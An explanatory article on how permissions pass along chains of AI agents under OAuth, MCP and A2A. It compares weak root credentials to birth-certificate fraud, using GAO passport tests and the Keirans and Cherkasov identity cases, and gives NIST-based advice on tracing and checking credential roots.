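# Weak root credentials and cascading trust in AI agent delegation chains

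## How AI agents receive permissions and pass them on

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants by which a person lets an AI agent act on her behalf, and the agent lets other agents and tools do parts of the work. Whoever makes the first grant has to use evidence from outside the system to check that this is the right person, that she works for the organization, and that she may spend the money. Everyone later in the chain checks that the permission itself is genuine and in date, then acts on it. So if someone skips a check at the start, hardly anyone makes it later. Paper documents have the same weakness. A passport office relies on a birth certificate from another office, so the birth certificate is a *breeder document*, an identity document that people use to obtain other, more valuable ones.

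Software systems that use OAuth deliberately evaluate an organisation's access policies when they create a token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts, presents this as a simplification. In older designs, every server had to work out from the policies whether to allow each request, and someone had to keep those policies consistent across all the servers. Under OAuth, a server that receives a token "only needs to validate the access token". This saves a lot of work, but security then depends heavily on the decision to issue the token.

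### Credentials and the checks on them

A *credential* is something a party presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a passport, a key or a token. The *issuer* checks evidence and grants the credential. The *verifier* later sees the credential and decides whether to act on it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the issuer to a passport office and the verifier to a bouncer. The bouncer checks the photograph and the date, but does not ask the passport office what evidence the applicant provided.

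A *token* is a digital credential that a program sends with a request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a string of characters that is either a reference number the verifier looks up or a signed statement that contains the permission itself. The token's *scope* is the set of actions and resources it permits, such as reading one calendar. Its *expiry* is the time after which verifiers must refuse it. To end it sooner, the issuer must *revoke* it. Many tokens also name an *audience*, the server meant to accept them. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

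Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. Either can exist without the other. A guard may recognize Ana and still keep her out of the server room, while a cinema ticket admits whoever holds it. Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth deals only with authorization, so a valid token shows that somebody granted access but not who is now using it. To log people in, companies add an authentication protocol such as OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth. With a few exceptions, the OAuth specification does not define how users prove their identity when they grant access. It covers what happens after that identity has been established.

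### Agents, tools and three protocols

AI agents are systems that can make decisions and take action towards complex goals with limited human supervision, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In practice, an agent is usually a language model plus the software that carries out the steps the model chooses. A *tool* is a program or service that the agent can call, such as a calendar or a payment service. A *sub-agent* is an agent that takes over part of a task from another agent.

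A sub-agent can run inside the same service as its parent or outside it. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the data company Eon with about twenty specialist agents inside one service, where ordinary function calls separate them well enough. Other agents had to run outside the service. One held production credentials that the assistant should not have, and customers wanted to plug in their own agents, whose code Eon would never see. Permissions become difficult to manage when agents run outside their parent's service, and developers mainly rely on three protocols to do it.

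OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. She approves the program's request at an *authorization server*, which issues the program an access token. The program then presents the token to the server that holds her data. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's photographs from a photo-sharing site.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a uniform way to find and call tools and data sources. The agent's side runs an MCP client, which connects to the tool through an MCP server. For tools reached over the web, the client and server can use OAuth to control access. In the July 2026 revision, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes this control optional, but a server that adopts it must accept only tokens meant for itself and must not pass any others along.

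The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another whose tools, memory and model it cannot see. The receiving agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. The calling agent sends a message, and the work proceeds as a *task* with an identifier and a status. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project now belongs, like MCP, to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

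Anyone who builds a delegation chain from OAuth, MCP and A2A still has to design the links between grants. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compared the available standards and found that OAuth handles a single *hop*, meaning one grant in a chain, well enough but has no way to link several hops together. A2A leaves decisions about permissions to other protocols.

### Ana books a trip

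Ana, an employee, asks an assistant agent to book a business trip. The assistant hands the flight search to one agent and the payment to another, and the booking agent calls the airline's payment tool. The permissions shrink on the way:

| Party | What it may do | Spending limit | Expiry | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read and send mail, read her calendar, spend | $10,000 a month | End of her employment | Her employer |
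| Assistant agent | Read Ana's calendar, spend | $1,500 | 24 hours | Ana |
| Flight-search agent | Search for flights | $0 | End of the search | Assistant agent |
| Booking agent | Pay one airline | $800 | One hour | Assistant agent |

It would have been simpler for Ana to give the assistant her password. The assistant could then have sent mail in her name and spent $10,000, and the company's logs would have recorded both as Ana's actions. This practice is common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that followed the concept paper, describes users who share their own logins with agents and developers who equip agents with API keys, which are long-lived strings that give anyone holding them access to a service without proving who the holder is. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run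 them on shared API keys. Ana's company instead runs its own authorization server.

**From the employer to Ana.** The chain begins when the company, as issuer, opens Ana's account, before any agent is involved. Personnel looks at her passport and contract, and finance sets her monthly limit. Her account is the *root credential*, the first credential in the chain and the only one that rests on evidence from outside the system. From then on, the verifier is the company's login service, which checks a password and perhaps a code from her phone, but not her passport. If the company had opened the account for an impostor, it would be a *false root*, meaning a root credential that went to the wrong party or rested on false evidence. The term does not cover a sound account whose password someone later steals.

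**From Ana to the assistant.** The assistant first calls the calendar's MCP server without a token. The server rejects the call and directs the assistant to the company's authorization server, where Ana logs in and sees that the assistant is requesting permission to read her calendar and spend up to $1,500 within 24 hours. She approves. Before issuing a token, the authorization server checks Ana's login, the identity of the program making the request, and whether Ana holds the permissions she is about to share. The check on the program can be weak. MCP recommends a method in which the program identifies itself by a web address, and the authorization server fetches a description from there. Dissanayaka points out that this identifies the program without authenticating the running copy of the agent.

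The assistant now holds separate tokens for the calendar and for spending, since each token has its own audience. When the assistant reads the calendar, the calendar server is the verifier. It checks that the token comes from an issuer it trusts, lists this server as its audience, has not expired and covers reading. It does not check whether Ana would still want the assistant to look. She gave her consent once, and Dissanayaka notes that an agent may still be acting on one consent hundreds of calls later.

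Some systems repeat part of the original decision. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes software in which an administrator lists the tools an agent may use. The system checks that list at every call, so a change can take effect on the next call without a new token. This improves on checking permissions only when a token is issued, but the system does not recheck the evidence behind Ana's account.

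**From the assistant to the flight-search agent.** A travel company runs the flight-search agent, so the assistant first fetches its agent card and checks the signature if there is one. Ghumare warns in the second part of the A2A guide that although the signature protects the card against tampering, the caller must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. The assistant then sends the destination and dates. It doesn't pass on its calendar access because it has no need to.

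Here the flight-search agent is the verifier. It must authenticate the assistant's request and check that the assistant may open a task. The credential's issuer is whichever authorization server the travel company relies on, because the early A2A specification did not cover how callers obtain credentials. The flight-search agent cannot spend money because it holds no token that a payment tool would accept.

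The receiving agent may also get no information about Ana. Schifter's team found no standard place in A2A to identify the user making a request, so the receiving agent gets only the identity of the service that called it. The team worked around this by putting the user's identity in the conversation identifier, which was possible because Eon controlled both ends of the connection. The omission hardly matters for a search of public fares.

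**From the assistant to the booking agent.** Because this hop involves money, the narrowing has to be exact. The assistant asks the company's authorization server, which is again the issuer, for a permission for the booking agent, limited to one airline, $800 and one hour. The server checks that the assistant's own permission is still valid and that the new limits fit inside the old ones. It also checks how much of the $1,500 the assistant has already committed, since two grants of $800 would exceed it. Narrowing a permission so that the receiver gets no more than the giver had is called *attenuation*. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as the defining constraint on delegated identity, meaning that each hop must narrow the set of permitted actions.

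Ana's company had to build most of this itself. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "files:read", with no obvious room for an airline and a dollar amount. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests for such detail. AGNTCY explains that A2A requests also lack a field naming the operation the caller wants, so the booking agent has to infer from the text of the message that it should buy a ticket. As the verifier, the booking agent can check that the assistant may open a task with it, but the $800 limit has to be enforced somewhere else.

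Suppose the only seat left costs $870. The booking agent can pause its task and report that it needs authorization. The assistant can then pause its own task, and the request goes back up the chain to Ana. A2A version 1.0 standardises the pause and the request's route to her, but it does not define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The latest working draft adds that agents must not assume one approval extends to later messages in the same task. Ana's company has to decide the undefined points itself, without asking her for approval so often that she clicks "allow" by reflex, a habit NIST calls consent fatigue.

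**From the booking agent to the payment tool.** The payment tool is an MCP server, and under MCP's rules the booking agent may send it only tokens from the tool's own authorization server, so a token from Ana's company won't work. The booking agent therefore takes its $800 permission to the airline's authorization server, which has an agreement with Ana's company. That server checks that the permission came from Ana's company, that the hour has not run out and that the purchase is within the limit, then issues a new token. The new token is genuine, but the airline relied on a credential someone else issued when it created it. No settled standard exists for this step between organisations; AGNTCY refers to an internet draft still in progress.

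The payment tool is the last verifier. It checks the new token's issuer, audience, expiry and scope, compares the price with the limit, and takes the payment. If it needs to call a bank's system to do so, it must obtain its own credential for that call instead of forwarding the booking agent's token. Dissanayaka describes this as a defence against a server replaying a token it was only holding in transit.

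The airline could learn more or less about the earlier hops depending on what the issuers write into the tokens. AGNTCY describes a fuller token that would record the user, each agent acting for her and the task identifier, but its software does not issue such tokens yet. From such a token, the airline could read Ana's name and trace the request back through the booking agent and the assistant. It would still have no information about the passport that personnel looked at, or about whether anyone looked at one.

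## How one weak birth certificate leads to a chain of genuine documents

The office that issued Ana's passport also had to rely on earlier documents. In the United States, a first-time applicant must supply evidence of citizenship, such as a birth certificate, and an identity document with a photograph or physical description, most often a driver's licence. *Undercover Tests Show Passport Issuance Process Remains Vulnerable to Fraud* (Kutz, 2010) notes that Americans use their passports to board flights, apply for loans, show employers that they may work, and obtain driver's licences, among other things. A passport and a licence can therefore each help someone get the other. The birth certificate comes before both, and people who want a false identity usually start there.

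### From weak evidence to genuine documents

In the 1980s, an American man wanted to collect welfare benefits under several names. He obtained the death certificates of two people born within a year or two of him, and used them to get birth certificates from the counties where the two were born. He used each birth certificate to get an identity card from the motor vehicle department, then used the certificate and card together to get a Social Security number, which US agencies, employers and banks use to identify people. He then claimed benefits in each name at different offices. *Birth Certificate Fraud* (1988), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the case. It found that almost everyone who committed this kind of fraud first used a birth certificate to get other identity documents, and then used those to get benefits or commit further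 crimes.

The mechanism has four steps. The details below come from the watchdog's later report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Birth Certificate Fraud* (2000).

1. An office accepts weak evidence once. In 2000, 47 US states would register a birth after the legal deadline because someone swore to have personal knowledge of it.
2. The office puts its own authority in place of that evidence. It issues a certificate with a seal and a registrar's signature, and everyone who sees the certificate later relies on those. Fourteen states issued certificates for late registrations without any summary of the evidence behind them.
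3. The next office tests whether the certificate is authentic. Staff look for erasures, smudges, correction fluid and misspelt words. If the registrar really did issue the certificate, it passes.
4. That office issues a document of its own, which the holder takes to another office along with the certificate.

Fraud gets harder to detect with each genuine document an impostor obtains. Passport staff told the inspector general that impostors are almost impossible to catch once they have a genuine passport. Someone who starts with a counterfeit birth certificate can use it to get genuine identity documents, then use those to buy a genuine birth certificate. She can then throw the counterfeit away, and nobody who examines her papers will find a forgery.

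If a passport, a licence and a Social Security card were all issued on the basis of the same birth certificate, the extra documents add very little evidence about who the holder is. A verifier who sees all three may still assume that three offices have checked her identity.

### Why birth certificates are weak evidence

A birth certificate proves that a birth took place and was recorded, but it cannot show that the adult holding it is the person whose birth it records. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered this mismatch the central problem. Registries exist to record births and issue copies, and easy access suits that purpose. Passport and benefit offices want proof of identity, which registries never set out to provide. Some state health departments also had a financial reason to keep access easy, because selling certificates was their only source of revenue.

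In 2000, 6,422 offices in the United States issued birth certificates, including those of county clerks, mayors and justices of the peace. Because formats, paper and signatures varied, there were more than 14,000 legitimate versions. No clerk can know what all of them look like, and one local office was printing its own on plain white paper. The HHS Office of Inspector General had counted nearly 7,000 local offices in 1988 and recommended fewer offices and standard forms, but little had changed by 2000.

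Birth certificates also never expire. A state can add watermarks and security threads to new ones, but the old ones remain valid, so a forger can copy those instead. Puerto Rico passed a law cancelling all its older certificates.

Getting a genuine copy of someone else's certificate was also easy. In 14 states, virtually anyone who knew a person's name and date of birth could buy one from at least some offices. California law prohibited offices from asking buyers for identification. All 53 main registries that answered the inspector general's survey accepted requests by post, but only 11 required proof of identity with them. Some registrars said they would accept a library card, a bus pass or a utility bill as proof of identity. These figures from 2000 explain how the frauds below were possible, but they may not describe current practice.

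### Three different failures

A registrar's clerk, a thief and a forger can each put a false birth certificate into circulation, but no single check will detect all three kinds of fraud.

| Failure | What is false | Does inspecting the certificate expose it? | Does comparing it with the register expose it? | What else can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit certificate | The paper | Sometimes, if the forgery is poor | Yes, unless the forger copied a real entry | Social Security and licence records |
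| Genuine certificate held by an impostor | The claim that the holder is the person named | No | Only if the register shows that the person has died | Fingerprints, DNA, people who knew the real person |
| False entry in the register | The recorded birth | No | No, because the certificate and the entry agree | Hospital records, the named parents' relatives, a missing childhood |

Which document is the false root depends on the case. No office issued the counterfeit certificate, so the false root is the first genuine document that an office grants based on it. If the register entry is false, the birth certificate itself is the false root. If a registrar sells a copy to an impostor, that copy is the false root. If the impostor instead steals the certificate from its rightful owner, the certificate is sound, and the false root is the next document that an office issues to the thief. Repairing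 such a chain requires knowing which office made the mistake.

Passport staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that impostors with genuine certificates accounted for 85 percent of the birth certificate fraud they saw. Staff at a federal intelligence centre in El Paso said such impostors made 90 percent of false claims. Both figures cover only detected fraud, and impostors with genuine papers are harder to catch than people with forgeries, so their real share may well be higher.

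Some frauds fit more than one row of the table. After a car accident, investigators found a set of birth certificates that they linked to $1 million in welfare and food stamp fraud. Some were genuine certificates sold by the people named on them. Others were counterfeits, which would also have passed an inspection of the paper because they were printed on genuine banknote paper from a state registry. The investigators suspected an insider had taken the paper.

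### Counterfeit certificates: the GAO's undercover tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the passport system with counterfeits twice. For the GAO's *Undercover Tests Reveal Significant Vulnerabilities in State's Passport Issuance Process* (2009), staff made birth certificates and driver's licences with software, hardware and materials that anyone could buy. One investigator applied for four passports under four names, three at post offices and one at the State Department's passport office in Washington. The State Department issued all four, each within eight days.

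Two of the applications had obvious faults. In one, the investigator gave his age as 53 but used a Social Security number that belonged to a fictitious five-year-old. In the other, he used the number of a man who had died in 1965. The counter staff carefully checked each line of the form against the birth certificate and the licence, but this was the wrong comparison because GAO staff had put the same invented details on all three.

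The application in Washington had an extra step. In July 2008, the investigator used counterfeit papers to get a genuine District of Columbia identity card from the motor vehicle department. In August, he presented that card with a counterfeit New York birth certificate, and the State Department issued the passport the same day. If a passport examiner had checked with the motor vehicle department, it would have truthfully confirmed that the card was genuine.

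In January 2009 the investigator bought a ticket for a domestic flight in one of the false names. He used the matching passport to check in and get through airport security, then left the airport and cancelled the ticket. Airport staff could not have caught the fraud by examining the passport more closely, because the passport was genuine.

State Department officials gave the GAO several reasons why they had not checked more. They could not verify birth certificates in real time, and other agencies restricted access to their records, partly over privacy. The department did compare Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration's records, but many of the mismatches turned out to be typing errors. This matters for anyone designing a check, because staff learn to ignore warnings when most of them are false.

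The GAO tried again in 2010 with seven applications, all supported by counterfeit Florida birth certificates. Kutz told a Senate subcommittee that the State Department had issued five passports and refused two. Three of the five reached the investigators, and the department recovered the other two from the post before delivery. Examiners who approved applications had missed or ignored many warning signs:

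- An applicant aged 62 had a Social Security number issued in 2009.
- One man looked about ten years older in one of his photographs than in the other.
- Another man was 5 feet 10 inches tall on his form and 6 feet tall on his licence. He collected his passport the next day.
- One application combined a California mailing address, a West Virginia home address and a Washington telephone number.
- A West Virginia licence had the name of the city misspelt.
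- The same investigator's photograph appeared on several applications under different names.

Both refused applications drew scrutiny because the applicant's details did not match Social Security records. In one case, the investigator told a State Department employee that he had recently been a victim of identity theft and had a new number. But the department also checked the birth certificate with Florida's registry, whose records showed that it was counterfeit. In the other case, officials also looked up the driver's licence in a police database and found that it did not belong to the applicant.

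Once officials realized they were dealing with a GAO test, they ran the photographs through facial recognition software and found two more applications, whose passports they recovered from the post. The three passports that got through all had a photograph of the same investigator, so the department could have caught them with the same search. It had the means to detect every one of these frauds, but normally used them only after something had raised suspicion.

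In the GAO's eleven applications, examiners caught the fraud when they compared the applicant's papers with records held by someone else, but learned almost nothing by comparing the papers with one another. Even those records would not have helped against an impostor who used a real person's certificate and Social Security number, because every detail would have matched. Eleven applications are too few to show how often such fraud succeeds, particularly since the GAO planted many of the warning signs on purpose.

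### A real identity in the wrong hands: Matthew Keirans

Death records can expose an impostor if the rightful owner of the identity is dead. According to the GAO, between July 2005 and August 2008 the State Department and the FBI compared passport records with state death records and found 112 people who had obtained passports with dead Americans' birth certificates. Death records can be slow to reach the state of birth. In 2000, most states took one to six months to tell another state that someone born there had died, and a few took a year or more. An impostor can also be exposed sooner by chance. In a case from the 1988 report, a young cemetery caretaker bought a dead infant's birth certificate and tried to use it to open a bank account, but the teller was the infant's mother.

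None of this helps when the rightful owner is alive. *Former Hospital Administrator Sentenced to 12 Years in Federal Prison*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, describes one such case. Matthew Keirans and William Woods worked together at a hot dog cart in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the late 1980s. Keirans took over Woods's identity and lived under it for three decades. In 2013 a hospital in Iowa City relied on identity documents in Woods's name to hire Keirans as a senior computer administrator, and gave him the highest level of access to its systems. From 2014 to 2022 he took out nine loans worth over $250,000 from two credit unions.

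Prosecutors list a Kentucky birth certificate among the "false documents" that Keirans obtained but don't say whether it was forged or a genuine copy. A genuine copy may not have been hard to get, since Kentucky was one of the 14 states with open access to birth records in 2000. Either way, a clerk who checked a certificate bearing Woods's correct details against the register would have found a match, because Woods's birth was real.

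In August 2019 Woods, who was homeless, went to a bank branch in Los Angeles. He had discovered that someone was running up debts in his name, and he wanted to close the accounts. He showed the manager his real Social Security card and an authentic California identity card. Because the accounts held a lot of money, the manager asked him a series of security questions, which Woods could not answer.

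The questions were a sensible precaution against a thief who turns up with a customer's papers. But here the customer was Keirans, who had been running the accounts and so was the one likely to know the answers. The bank was checking whether Woods was the person it had been dealing with, and it correctly found that he was not. The bank could not tell from this check that it had been dealing with the wrong person all along.

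The bank called the police, who made the same mistake and telephoned Keirans. He told them he had given nobody in California permission to use his accounts, and he faxed them false identity documents. The police arrested Woods. He insisted throughout the case that he was not Keirans, and a judge found him mentally unfit to stand trial. He spent 428 days in jail and 147 days in a mental hospital, where the court ordered him to take psychotropic drugs. In March 2021 he pleaded no contest in exchange for his release, and the court ordered him to use only his "true name, Matthew Keirans".

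Woods kept trying to get his name back. In January 2023 he found out where Keirans worked and wrote to the hospital's security department, which referred the complaint to local police. Keirans claimed to be the son of an elderly man in Kentucky, so Detective Ian Mallory obtained DNA evidence rather than trying to settle which man had the better papers. The DNA proved that the elderly man was Woods's father, not Keirans's. Keirans confessed when Mallory confronted him with the result in July 2023.

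DNA evidence could settle the matter because Keirans could not have obtained it from an office by showing a document. The test also required a living relative and a detective willing to suspect Keirans, who had the job, the house and the credit history. By then, Woods had been telling officials the truth about who he was for more than three years.

### A false entry in the register: Sergey Cherkasov

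The Russian Sergey Cherkasov lived for years as Victor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian who, unlike Woods, never existed. In the FBI's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, an affidavit from March 2023, an agent describes him as a Russian intelligence officer with a long-term false identity. Prazeres reports in *Governo Lula abre caminho pra retorno de suposto espião à Rússia* (2026) that a Brazilian court convicted Cherkasov of fraud and that he still denies being a spy.

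The affidavit makes it possible to follow the chain by date:

| Date | What "Ferreira" obtained | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2009 | Brazilian birth certificate | Unknown; police found no records to support the birth |
| 30 September 2010 | Brazilian identity papers, followed by a passport | The birth certificate |
| Late 2017 | US tourist visa | The passport and a sworn application |
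| March 2018 | Place at a US university | The passport and, to show he could pay, Irish bank statements in Ferreira's name |
| June 2018 | US student visa | The passport, the university's confirmation and the earlier visa |
| August 2018 | US bank accounts | The passport |
| March 2022 | Internship at the International Criminal Court | Security checks on "Ferreira" |

Cherkasov first entered Brazil in June 2010 on his Russian passport. The birth certificate was already more than seven months old, so someone had probably prepared it for him.

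Cherkasov understood how one approval leads to another. After his interview for the student visa, he drafted a message to the person the FBI believes was his handler. He wrote that the embassy officer "just checked my previous visa", looked at a certificate, asked how long he was staying and who was paying, and approved the application. He was delighted that they had applied for the tourist visa first. The false name also weakened checks outside immigration. According to the FBI, the information he gave his American bank led it not to run additional checks for links to sanctioned organisations.

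By 2022 he had befriended a woman in Brazil whose job included certifying signatures and copies of documents. When he did not have his national identity card with him, she certified a photograph of it on his phone. He used her certification to get a new driver's licence and new birth certificates, and to begin a citizenship application. He was now using later documents to get new copies of the earliest one, his birth certificate. He gave her a necklace worth $400 and recommended her to his superiors as someone who could help with documents in future.

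The documents themselves contained at least one clue. Brazilian police later found that a driver's licence in Ferreira's name had a photograph of a different man and a signature that did not match the one in his passport. Each document might have passed on its own, and apparently nobody had compared the two.

Information from outside Brazil exposed the fraud. In early April 2022 the CIA warned the Brazilian police that Cherkasov, a Russian officer, was flying back to São Paulo after Dutch officials had refused him entry on his way to the court. The warning is described in a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2025. When police questioned Cherkasov, he insisted that he was Brazilian, and his passport, voter card and military service certificate were all genuine.

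Police then looked into the birth certificate, which named a real Brazilian woman, since dead, as Ferreira's mother. A close relative told investigators that she had known the woman well and had never heard of her having a child. The hospital where Ferreira was supposedly born no longer existed. Brazil also sent Cherkasov's fingerprints and details to the Russian consulate in São Paulo, which confirmed in May 2022 that he was a Russian citizen and gave his real name. Like Woods's DNA, the relative's memory and the fingerprints did not depend on any document in the chain.

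How the false birth got into the register is unclear. The NZ Herald article mentions local corruption and an exception for rural births, under which Brazilian authorities issue a certificate to anyone who declares before two witnesses that a baby was born to at least one Brazilian parent. The rural exception fits Ferreira's case poorly, because his recorded birthplace was Rio de Janeiro. NDTV's *Russian Spy Agency Might Have Planted Brazilian Birth Records 30 Years Ago* (2025) raises the possibility that Russian agents had planted the entries decades earlier. The 2009 date on Ferreira's certificate does not rule this out, because a registry can issue a new certificate from an old entry.

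Cherkasov received a 15-year sentence, later reduced to five. Brazil ordered his expulsion in July 2026, to take effect after he serves his sentence or when a court releases him. Russia was meanwhile negotiating to exchange him for another prisoner, according to Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The police wondered how many other birth certificates were like his. Michael Schwirtz, one of the Times reporters, told Rogin and Zahn in *How Russia used Brazil as a spy factory for global espionage* that the programme was meant to ensure that "anybody looking into their background will find only Brazilians". With no forgeries to find, the police searched for what agents called "ghosts", people who had genuine birth certificates but no trace of a childhood in Brazil, and who appeared as adults and quickly collected one identity document after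 another.

The search covered millions of birth records, passports, driver's licences and social security numbers. Many of the databases were difficult to link, and agents had to do much of the work by hand. Over three years they identified at least nine Russian officers, most of whom had already left Brazil.

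## Find the roots of an agent system and check them

The Brazilian police started with adults who had genuine papers and traced those papers back to births that nobody remembered. The owner of an agent system can likewise trace its credentials back to their roots before anything goes wrong, and usually has far fewer records to search.

### Work backwards from an action

Start with an action that an agent can take and that would do real harm if the wrong party caused it. Then trace it:

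1. Find the verifier that allows the action, and list the facts it relies on.
2. For each fact, write down who accepted it and on what evidence.
3. If the evidence is a credential that another party in the system issued, go to that issuer and ask the same question.
4. Stop when the evidence comes from outside the system, such as a passport, a phone call or a name that someone typed into a form. The decision to accept that evidence is a root.

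A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key, so the trace also has to cover how the verifier learned which key to trust and who can use it.

The grants that run from Ana to the booking agent have one root, her account. The $800 payment to the airline also relies on facts about programs and keys, which have roots of their own. Suppose that Ana forgot her password in March and the helpdesk reset it over the phone. The trace then looks like this:

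| Fact the payment relies on | Who accepted it | Evidence at the root |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's server issued the token | Payment tool | An engineer's choice of which key to trust |
| Ana's company allowed the purchase | Airline's authorization server | The key the company handed over when the two firms signed their agreement |
| The booking agent sent the request | Airline's authorization server | A secret that someone gave the program when installing it |
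| Ana approved the budget | Company's authorization server | A click on a consent screen |
| The program named on that screen was the assistant | Company's authorization server | What a developer entered at registration |
| The person who clicked was Ana | Company's login service | A phone call to the helpdesk |
| The payment tool belongs to the airline | Booking agent | The tool's description of itself |

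Since March, control of the account has depended on the phone call, but an auditor who checked only the personnel files would find Ana's passport and look no further.

If there are two ways to get the same credential, both need tracing, because an impostor can choose between them. The trace may also reach another organization that won't say how it checks people. In that case, what it has promised serves as the root and needs to be written down.

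Most agent systems have the same few kinds of root:

| Root | What someone checks | What it unlocks | How it fails | How the failure shows | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account opening and login | Identity papers at the start, then a password or phone code | Everything the person may do or delegate | An impostor opens the account | The real person complains, or one face appears under two names | Confirm the papers with their source and match the person to them |
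| Account recovery | Whatever the helpdesk asks | The same account | A caller talks staff into a reset | The user is locked out, or new grants follow a reset | Repeat the original identity check |
| Consent screen | That a logged-in person clicked | A token for the program that asked | The user clicks by reflex or misreads the request | Grants that the user doesn't recognize | Separate approval for risky actions |
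| Software registration | Sometimes nothing, sometimes control of a web address | The chance to ask users for consent | A stranger registers under a familiar name | Programs with no known owner | Registration by a named, accountable owner |
| A program's first secret | Possession of the secret | Tokens in the program's name | Someone copies it from a file or log | Use from an unexpected machine | Attestation |
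| Self-description of a tool or agent | At most, a signature | Work and data that other agents send it | The owner describes it falsely | It behaves differently from its description | An approved list, with owners confirmed separately |
| Issuer's signing key | That the signature matches | Any token the issuer could create | A thief signs tokens | Verifiers accept tokens the issuer never recorded | Hardware that won't release the key, and regular replacement |

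### Inspecting a document and asking its source

Checks on people have the most developed standard. *Identity proofing* means establishing that an applicant is who she says she is, and NIST's Special Publication 800-63-4 contains the US government's rules for it. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides it into three steps. *Resolution* collects enough information to single out one real person. *Validation* confirms that her documents are genuine and her details accurate. *Verification* confirms that the documents belong to the person presenting them.

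During validation, the issuer inspects the document by looking at its security printing, scanning it or checking a digital signature. The issuer must also confirm the applicant's main details, including a government identifier, with an authoritative or credible source. An authoritative source is the office that issued the document, or a service with direct access to that office's records. A credible source is a regulated body that can trace its data to such an office or has compared the data across several sources.

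Checking a document with its source catches forgeries that inspection misses, but neither check stops an impostor who has someone else's genuine documents. The issuer therefore also has to confirm that the documents belong to the person presenting them. NIST accepts several methods, including comparing the person's face with the photograph, sending a code to an address connected with the document, and having the person log in to a related account.

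NIST forbids using questions about a person's history to verify identity, which would rule out the kind of test that William Woods failed at his own bank.

An *assurance level* is a grade for how well someone checked the evidence behind a credential. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three for identity proofing:

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote or on site, with or without staff | Same as IAL1 | On site, with trained staff present or attending by video through a controlled kiosk |
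| Documents | One fair, strong or superior | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
| Details confirmed with a source | Yes | Yes, or by checking the issuer's signature on superior evidence | Same as IAL2 |
| Matching the person | A code sent to a confirmed address can be enough | Stricter methods, with or without automated face matching | A face or other biometric comparison, and the issuer keeps a biometric sample |

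Documents can be fair, strong or superior evidence. Strong evidence needs a photograph or other biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular oversight. Superior evidence also contains digitally signed data, and a member of the issuer's staff must have attended the holder's enrolment. An ordinary birth certificate is not strong evidence because it has no photograph or fingerprint, but a driver's licence obtained using a birth certificate may well be.

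The grades therefore still depend on checks by earlier offices. For fair and strong evidence, NIST asks for a "reasonable expectation" that the issuer confirmed the holder's identity. IAL3 requires no better documents than IAL2, though it ties the applicant more closely to them. Sergey Cherkasov's passport was genuine and issued to him, so a closer match would not have exposed the invented birth. The biometric sample could help later if the same person appeared under another name.

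NIST also requires a check of death records in every identity proofing process. This blocks some of the frauds that used dead infants' names.

Ana's company does not meet even IAL1, because personnel looked at her passport and contract but nobody confirmed her details with an outside source. The company may decide that this is enough for an employee who comes to the office every day, but it should not then tell the airline that it proofed her identity to a NIST level.

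### Why account recovery often sets the real level

An account is only as well protected as the easiest way to take control of it. If a company examines every new employee's passport and requires a physical security key at login, but gives access to anyone who phones with an employee number and a date of birth, the account's assurance level is in practice that of the phone check.

A caller who persuades the helpdesk to issue a new password for Ana's account has obtained a false root. The company has to fix the helpdesk's procedure as well as change the password, or the caller can ring again. If a thief steals Ana's existing password, changing it deals with the theft, because the credential itself was sound.

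A similar gap can exist from the start. Suppose HR checks a new employee's identity on Monday and leaves her login device at reception on Tuesday. Whoever collects it is treated as the person HR checked. If an issuer hands over a login method in a separate session, NIST requires it to confirm that the recipient is the intended person, using a code from the earlier session or a biometric comparison. At IAL3, the issuer must use the biometric comparison.

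The simplest way to make recovery safer is to reduce how often people need it. NIST advises issuers to encourage people to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that losing a phone doesn't mean calling the helpdesk. According to IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, Reddit lets users register several devices and keep backup codes, but a user who loses her password, her devices and her codes loses the account for good.

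An employer can't permanently lock out its staff, but unlike Reddit, it can ask Ana to come to the office, where a manager knows her. If she is travelling, the helpdesk can restore her mail first and keep her from delegating spending until someone has repeated the original check. It should also notify her through an address or phone number that the caller didn't supply. The employer should record the reset in the agent system as a new root, with its own date and evidence. Otherwise the authorization server will keep relying on the passport check that personnel did years ago.

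### What a click on a consent screen proves

When Ana approves the assistant's request, the authorization server can verify that someone logged in as Ana clicked a button, but not whether she read the list of permissions or knew which program was requesting them.

Users are unlikely to read each request carefully when there are so many. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply. In *Back to the Future*, NIST compares the resulting consent fatigue to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until she approves one to make them stop.

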